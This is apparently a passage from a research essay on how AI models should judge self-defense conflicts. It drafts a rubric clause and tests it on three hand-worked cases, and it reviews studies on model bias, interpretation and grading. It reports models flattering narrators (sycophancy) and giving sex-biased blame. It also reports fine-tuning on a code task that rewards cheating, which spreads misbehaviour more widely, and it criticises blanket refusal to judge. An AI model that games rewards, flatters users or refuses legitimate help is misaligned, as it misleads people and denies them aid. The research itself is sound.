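These objections matter less if every alternative is worse. In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early forum post by O'Keefe, a critic argued that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway, so the important question was whether developers would do better to encode what people want. O'Keefe was willing to bet that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it, though he did not propose that AI follow every law.

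Surveys of public opinion are the most direct way to find out what people want. Kolt and colleagues note that researchers already collect preferences from diverse groups and derive principles for AI from public deliberation. This could work well where people broadly agree. But Kahan and Braman found that people with different values disagree even about how much danger a defendant was in. A survey would settle such disagreements by majority and bring common prejudices into the specification. A developer can still use surveys as a check, because a verdict that almost everyone rejects should be reconsidered.

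**Refusing to judge** would be simple to specify and fair to the person who isn't in the conversation. It makes sense when the answer depends on information only that person could supply. As a general policy, though, it would be hardest on people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a teenager pushed away a man who had grabbed her, he fell and broke his wrist, and she now feels guilty. An AI that told her it couldn't judge what happened would leave her with that guilt, even though her account already makes clear that she was entitled to push him.

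A general rule to minimize harm works well before a fight, when it favors leaving, locking the door or calling the police. It fails when force is the only way to survive. If every death counts equally and two men are certain to kill a woman unless she kills both, the rule requires her to let them kill her. The developer could give less weight to harm to attackers, but would then have to define who is an attacker, how imminent the attack must be, and how much the attacker's life counts. That would bring back most of the questions in the legal tests.

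**Human rights law** is the most promising supplement. Kolt and colleagues suggest it as one possible answer to unjust domestic laws. They note that Anthropic's original constitution for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that the revised one does not. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights limits lethal force in defense to what is "absolutely necessary" to protect a person from unlawful violence. By that standard, the owner with the broken leg could not shoot the bicycle thief, even where local law allowed it.

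But human rights treaties mainly bind governments, and Article 2 is little help in judging a punch outside a bar. It doesn't settle the argument over mistakes either. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights accepted England's test of honest belief in a case about Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man whom police shot after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. Human rights law is therefore most useful as a limit on deadly force where local law is too permissive. If a man in Texas asks whether he may shoot a thief fleeing with his property at night, a model could explain what state law allows and still tell him not to shoot.

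## A draft clause tried on three conflicts

A developer who wants a model to use the legal tests has to turn them into text that a grader can apply. We wrote the clause below as an illustration. No company uses it, and nobody has trained or tested a model on it.

1. **Danger.** If someone may get hurt soon, help them get safe before you do anything else.
2. **Purpose.** Work out whether the user wants to know the law, wants a verdict on what somebody did, or wants advice on what to do next. If you can't tell, ask.
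3. **Tests.** Take each use of force separately and ask, in this order: Who started it, and had that person clearly stopped? Was an unlawful attack happening or about to happen? Would something milder have stopped it? Was the force excessive compared with the threat? If the person was mistaken, was the mistake reasonable? Allow for fear and haste when you judge the past, but not when you give advice.
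4. **Missing facts.** Name any missing fact that could change the answer. Ask for it, or give a separate answer for each possibility.
5. **Law.** For legal questions, use the law of the place where the events happen. In a verdict, mention that laws differ only if the difference would change the answer.
6. **Swap.** The answer must stay the same if the people's race or sex is swapped. Their size, strength, injuries and history with each other do count.
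7. **Interpretation.** If a step is unclear, choose the reading that best protects people from unlawful violence, including violence by the user.

Some evidence supports asking the questions one at a time. When Jeong and Lee removed the ordered legal steps but kept their defense lawyer, a small model acquitted 68% of guilty defendants, up from 22%.

We worked through the three cases below by hand, so they show what the clause requires and not what a trained model would do.

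### A punch after a shove

The man outside the bar asks whether he was right to punch the stranger who shoved him.

| Step | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Danger | The fight is over, but the stranger fell on the pavement. Did he get up, or might he need a doctor? |
| Purpose | The man wants a verdict. |
| Who started it | The stranger did, on this account, because an argument isn't force. |
| Attack | One shove may be the end of an attack or the start of one. |
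| Milder means | Stepping back inside might have been enough. |
| Proportion | One ordinary punch is nondeadly force and isn't excessive against an attack that is still going on. |
| Mistake | If the stranger raised his fist, the man could reasonably expect a blow, even if none was coming. |
| Missing facts | What was the stranger doing just before the punch, and could the man have backed away? |
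| Law | The American duty to retreat applies only to deadly force, so the model can leave it out. |
| Swap | The verdict has to stay the same whatever the race of either man. |

The model would answer that the punch was justified if the stranger was still coming at him and he couldn't easily get away, but that it was retaliation, and wrong, if the stranger had already stopped. It would then ask which happened.

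Models seldom leave a question open in this way. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked three models 24 questions about ambiguous situations, such as why a supervisor had turned cold. Only nine of the 72 answers left the matter unresolved. The other 63 used words like "maybe" but still steered the user toward one conclusion. The exact share is uncertain because the models date from early 2025 and one researcher classified all the answers. But this pattern is why step 4 requires a separate answer for each possibility, since a model can add "maybe" to any verdict.

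If the developer had told the model only to judge as a reasonable person would, the model might have reached the same answer. But it might instead have told the man that anyone would have hit back, because the instruction leaves unclear whether "reasonable" means what people do or what they should do. A grader using that instruction would also have no basis for marking down a reply that never asks about the stranger's last movement.

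A model with the fixed rule "never endorse force" would tell the man he was wrong. That answer would be correct if the stranger had stopped, but it would blame the victim if the stranger was about to hit him again.

### A woman afraid of her partner

A woman writes that her partner has beaten her before and is drinking again. She asks what the law lets her do if he comes at her tonight.

Step 1 comes before the legal question. If he is in the home and she can get out safely, the reply should tell her in a few lines to leave, go where there are other people, and call the police. The model should also warn her that he may be able to read her messages.

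If she has time to read more, the model can answer what she asked. In most American states she may use force if he is attacking her or about to. She may use deadly force only if she reasonably believes she needs it to prevent something as serious as death, grave injury or rape. A man who is choking her may well kill her. Once he has stopped or fallen asleep, the law in most places no longer lets her attack him, however likely he is to do it again. Because she is asking in advance, the model gives her the strict version of the tests and tells her how to get a protective order and a safe place to stay.

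The most important missing fact for the legal answer is where she is. Florida's presumption of fear, for example, usually doesn't apply against someone who lives in the home. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use real-time location data to determine which law applies. That would work for a question about tonight, but it would give the wrong law if she had fled to another state and was asking about a fight at home, so the model should check the location with her.

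The swap step matters here because the user could be a man who is afraid of his wife. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, rewrote 11,270 conflicts from an internet forum in four versions each, one for every combination of the two people's sexes, and asked four models whether the narrator was to blame. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blaming the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds by 9% to 52%. The forum's disputes are mostly about matters such as rent and rude remarks, but if the pattern holds for violence, the models would judge a man who hits back at an abusive wife more harshly than a woman who does the same to her husband. Under step 6, the model could still consider which of them is stronger.

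"Judge as a reasonable person would" is little help here, because nobody has done anything yet for the model to judge. The model might tell her that a reasonable person would leave. That is often good advice, but it doesn't answer her question, and leaving can be dangerous too.

The fixed rule does more harm here than in the other two cases. A model that followed it strictly could give her a shelter's phone number but couldn't tell her that she may fight back while he is choking her.

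### Twenty seconds of video

A moderator at a social media company has a silent twenty-second clip. A man in a gray hoodie punches a man in a red cap twice. The second man falls and lies still, and the first man kicks him in the head. The company removes videos posted to celebrate an assault but allows footage of people defending themselves, and the moderator asks which kind of video this is.

The model first has to check whether the clip is live, because if it is, someone should call an ambulance. If it isn't, the moderator wants a verdict under the company's policy, not criminal law.

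The clip shows two separate uses of force. The punches could be assault or defense, because the video starts mid-fight and the man in the cap may have attacked first. A man lying still isn't attacking anyone, so the kick was almost certainly an assault, whatever happened earlier. The model's answer should include this judgment and add that a longer version of the video could change the assessment of the punches but probably not of the kick. It doesn't matter where the fight took place, because none of the legal systems compared earlier permits force against someone who is plainly no longer a threat.

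The company's own policy has to settle what follows from this. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model argues that a text breaks a written policy, another defends the text, and a third decides. Both sides must base their arguments on passages from the policy. When the researchers replaced a safety policy with one on Wikipedia vandalism, the system classified 90 of 100 edits correctly without retraining. A moderation team could likewise change its policy on fight videos without training a new model. But vandalism is usually visible in the edit itself, whereas the start of this fight is missing.

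Moderation software often accepts only one label. If the choices are "assault" and "defense", the model can't follow step 4. Xie and colleagues found a similar conflict in OpenAI's Model Spec, where one instruction is to produce output for other software without comment and another is to point out false premises. The simplest remedy is a third label, "unclear", which sends the clip to a person.

With the bare instruction, the model might fill in the missing start of the fight with whatever seems typical, which could depend on how the two men look. The fixed rule would probably make it label every punch an assault, so the company would also remove videos of victims defending themselves.

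### How differently models read the same words

The clause can help only if models interpret it in much the same way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of agreement using 56 principles adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. Five models judged whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two very broad principles, including one that calls for a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

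The researchers then took the five principles that had caused the most disagreement and told every model how to read them, using twelve methods based on how judges interpret statutes. One was to read the words narrowly, and another was to read them broadly in light of their purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such guidance. But some methods helped with one principle and not another, so a developer would have to test whether step 7 makes verdicts more consistent.

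Without guidance, the models tended to read principles broadly, so they might take "never endorse force" to forbid telling a woman that she may defend herself. A narrow reading would forbid only cheering on violence.

He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous principles, and disagreement often fell to almost nothing. One principle required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version only required them not to "promote or condone" these things. Most people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But an answer that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the second version and arguably fails the first. The researchers acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. A developer who revised our clause only to make graders agree might end up with "never endorse force" because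 it is easy to grade.

### A reasonable-person prompt in training

In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) used a reasonable-person prompt while fine-tuning a small model on a task that rewards cheating in computer code. Such fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations too. When a frozen copy of the model classified an answer as unethical during training, the system generated a better one and trained the model to prefer it.

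The main version of the review used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. After five runs, a larger model gave the trained models an average alignment score of 91, compared with 85 for models trained without any safeguard. Their performance on the coding task hardly changed.

Kolář then tried other review prompts. One described a reasonable person as someone who acts prudently, follows the law, avoids negligence and considers other people's safety. Another was based on the teachings of Jesus. The choice of prompt made a negligible difference.

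This is weak support for the legal standard. It suggests that almost any decent principle can help a model notice plainly bad answers, so the words "reasonable person" probably added little. The 24 test questions were also harmless, and the prompt applied to the model's own answers, not to what two people did in a fight. Asimov's laws and the reasonable person standard might well give different verdicts on the man outside the bar, since the first law forbids a robot to injure a human and makes no exception for attackers.

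### Why an instruction to ignore race is not enough

A model may not follow step 6 just because it is in the text. Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that such instructions can backfire. They gave two models 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and sex. With GPT-4.1, the average gap between the two answers was 3.9 on a log-odds scale. When they told the model to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and sex, the gap grew to 9.2.

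Letting the model send the question to a fresh copy of itself with those details removed worked better, since the copy can't be influenced by details it never receives. But when GPT-4.1 was told to ignore the details or imagine not knowing them, it used this option in only about a quarter to a third of cases, so a developer should make the check automatic.

The same copy could also receive the story as one about "person A" and "person B", without knowing which is the user, so that it can't tell which answer would please the user. According to *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models give in to mistaken opinions much less often when the opinion belongs to "they" instead of "I". *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) likewise reports that models judge a narrator more gently when the narrator is confiding in them. The copy could still be wrong. In the study by Yuan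 and colleagues, models more often replaced the narrator's interpretation with an equally confident one of their own when the story was in the third person.

This method works less well for the moderator's video, because a model has to describe the video to the copy. If that model describes a Black man's raised arm as a threat, the description will still present it as a threat after his race is removed.

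### Scoring the clause

A developer could test whether the clause is better than the two simpler instructions by running all three on the same few hundred stories and comparing the results on three measures.

**Agreement with lawyers** comes first. Several criminal lawyers would read each story separately, give a verdict, and list the missing facts that could change it. Lawyers disagree too, so the model should agree with them about as often as they agree with each other. The lawyers should also grade the model's reasoning on each test, because a model can guess a verdict. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared models' reasoning with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and found that the models drew vague conclusions where the court was firm and analyzed proportionality only superficially. Proportionality means something different in human rights law,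 but a model could be just as vague about it in self-defense cases.

Having AI models do the grading would be cheaper, but they differ in strictness. When Zhang and colleagues used three models as graders, one flagged 48% of the answers as problematic and the other two about 36%. Changing the grader could therefore affect the score more than changing the clause.

**Stability under swaps** is hard to measure because a model's verdicts can vary even when the story stays the same. Sharma and colleagues ran some of their stories five times unchanged, and on average 90% to 93% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts on a story matched its most common verdict on that story. We calculate that two runs of the same story would therefore disagree 10% to 20% of the time. Swapping the sexes changed 10.7% of the model's verdicts, which is no more than chance could produce. The evidence of bias is the direction of the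 changes, since 73% of them favored women and chance alone would give about half.

Averaging results across different conflicts can also hide bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models on emergency calls that either described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. The description made essentially no difference for a street fight in progress. It slightly raised the response to an aggressive drunk outside a bar, at least in English, and lowered the response to a man following someone home. A developer who combined these scenarios could conclude that race had no effect, so results for each kind of conflict should be reported separately.

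**Change when the other side's account is added** measures how much the model depends on who is telling the story. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 everyday conflicts, each told once by each side. In the public versions, Gemini cleared both narrators in 21% of the conflicts, Claude in 38%, DeepSeek in 43% and ChatGPT in 45%. Through the developer interfaces, the figure was 20% for ChatGPT and 82% for DeepSeek. The clause therefore needs testing in the product that people use. The chatbots had to answer with a single label, so they couldn't ask for the missing facts.

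To test our clause, the developer would first give the model one man's account and then add the other's. The model can be right to change its verdict, because the stranger may add a decisive fact, such as that he had already raised his open hands. The developer would count a change as a failure if the second account added no new fact, or if the model reversed its verdict because of a fact it hadn't named as missing before hearing that account. Suppose the second account contains a decisive fact in 200 stories and the model reverses its verdict in 60 of them. If it had named that fact as missing in 45 of the 60, the other 15 are avoidable mistakes.

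The developer needs all three measures because a useless rule can score very well on two of them. A model that always condemns force gives the same verdict after every swap and keeps that verdict when given the other man's account. Only the comparison with lawyers would show that it also condemns the woman who fought back while her partner was choking her.
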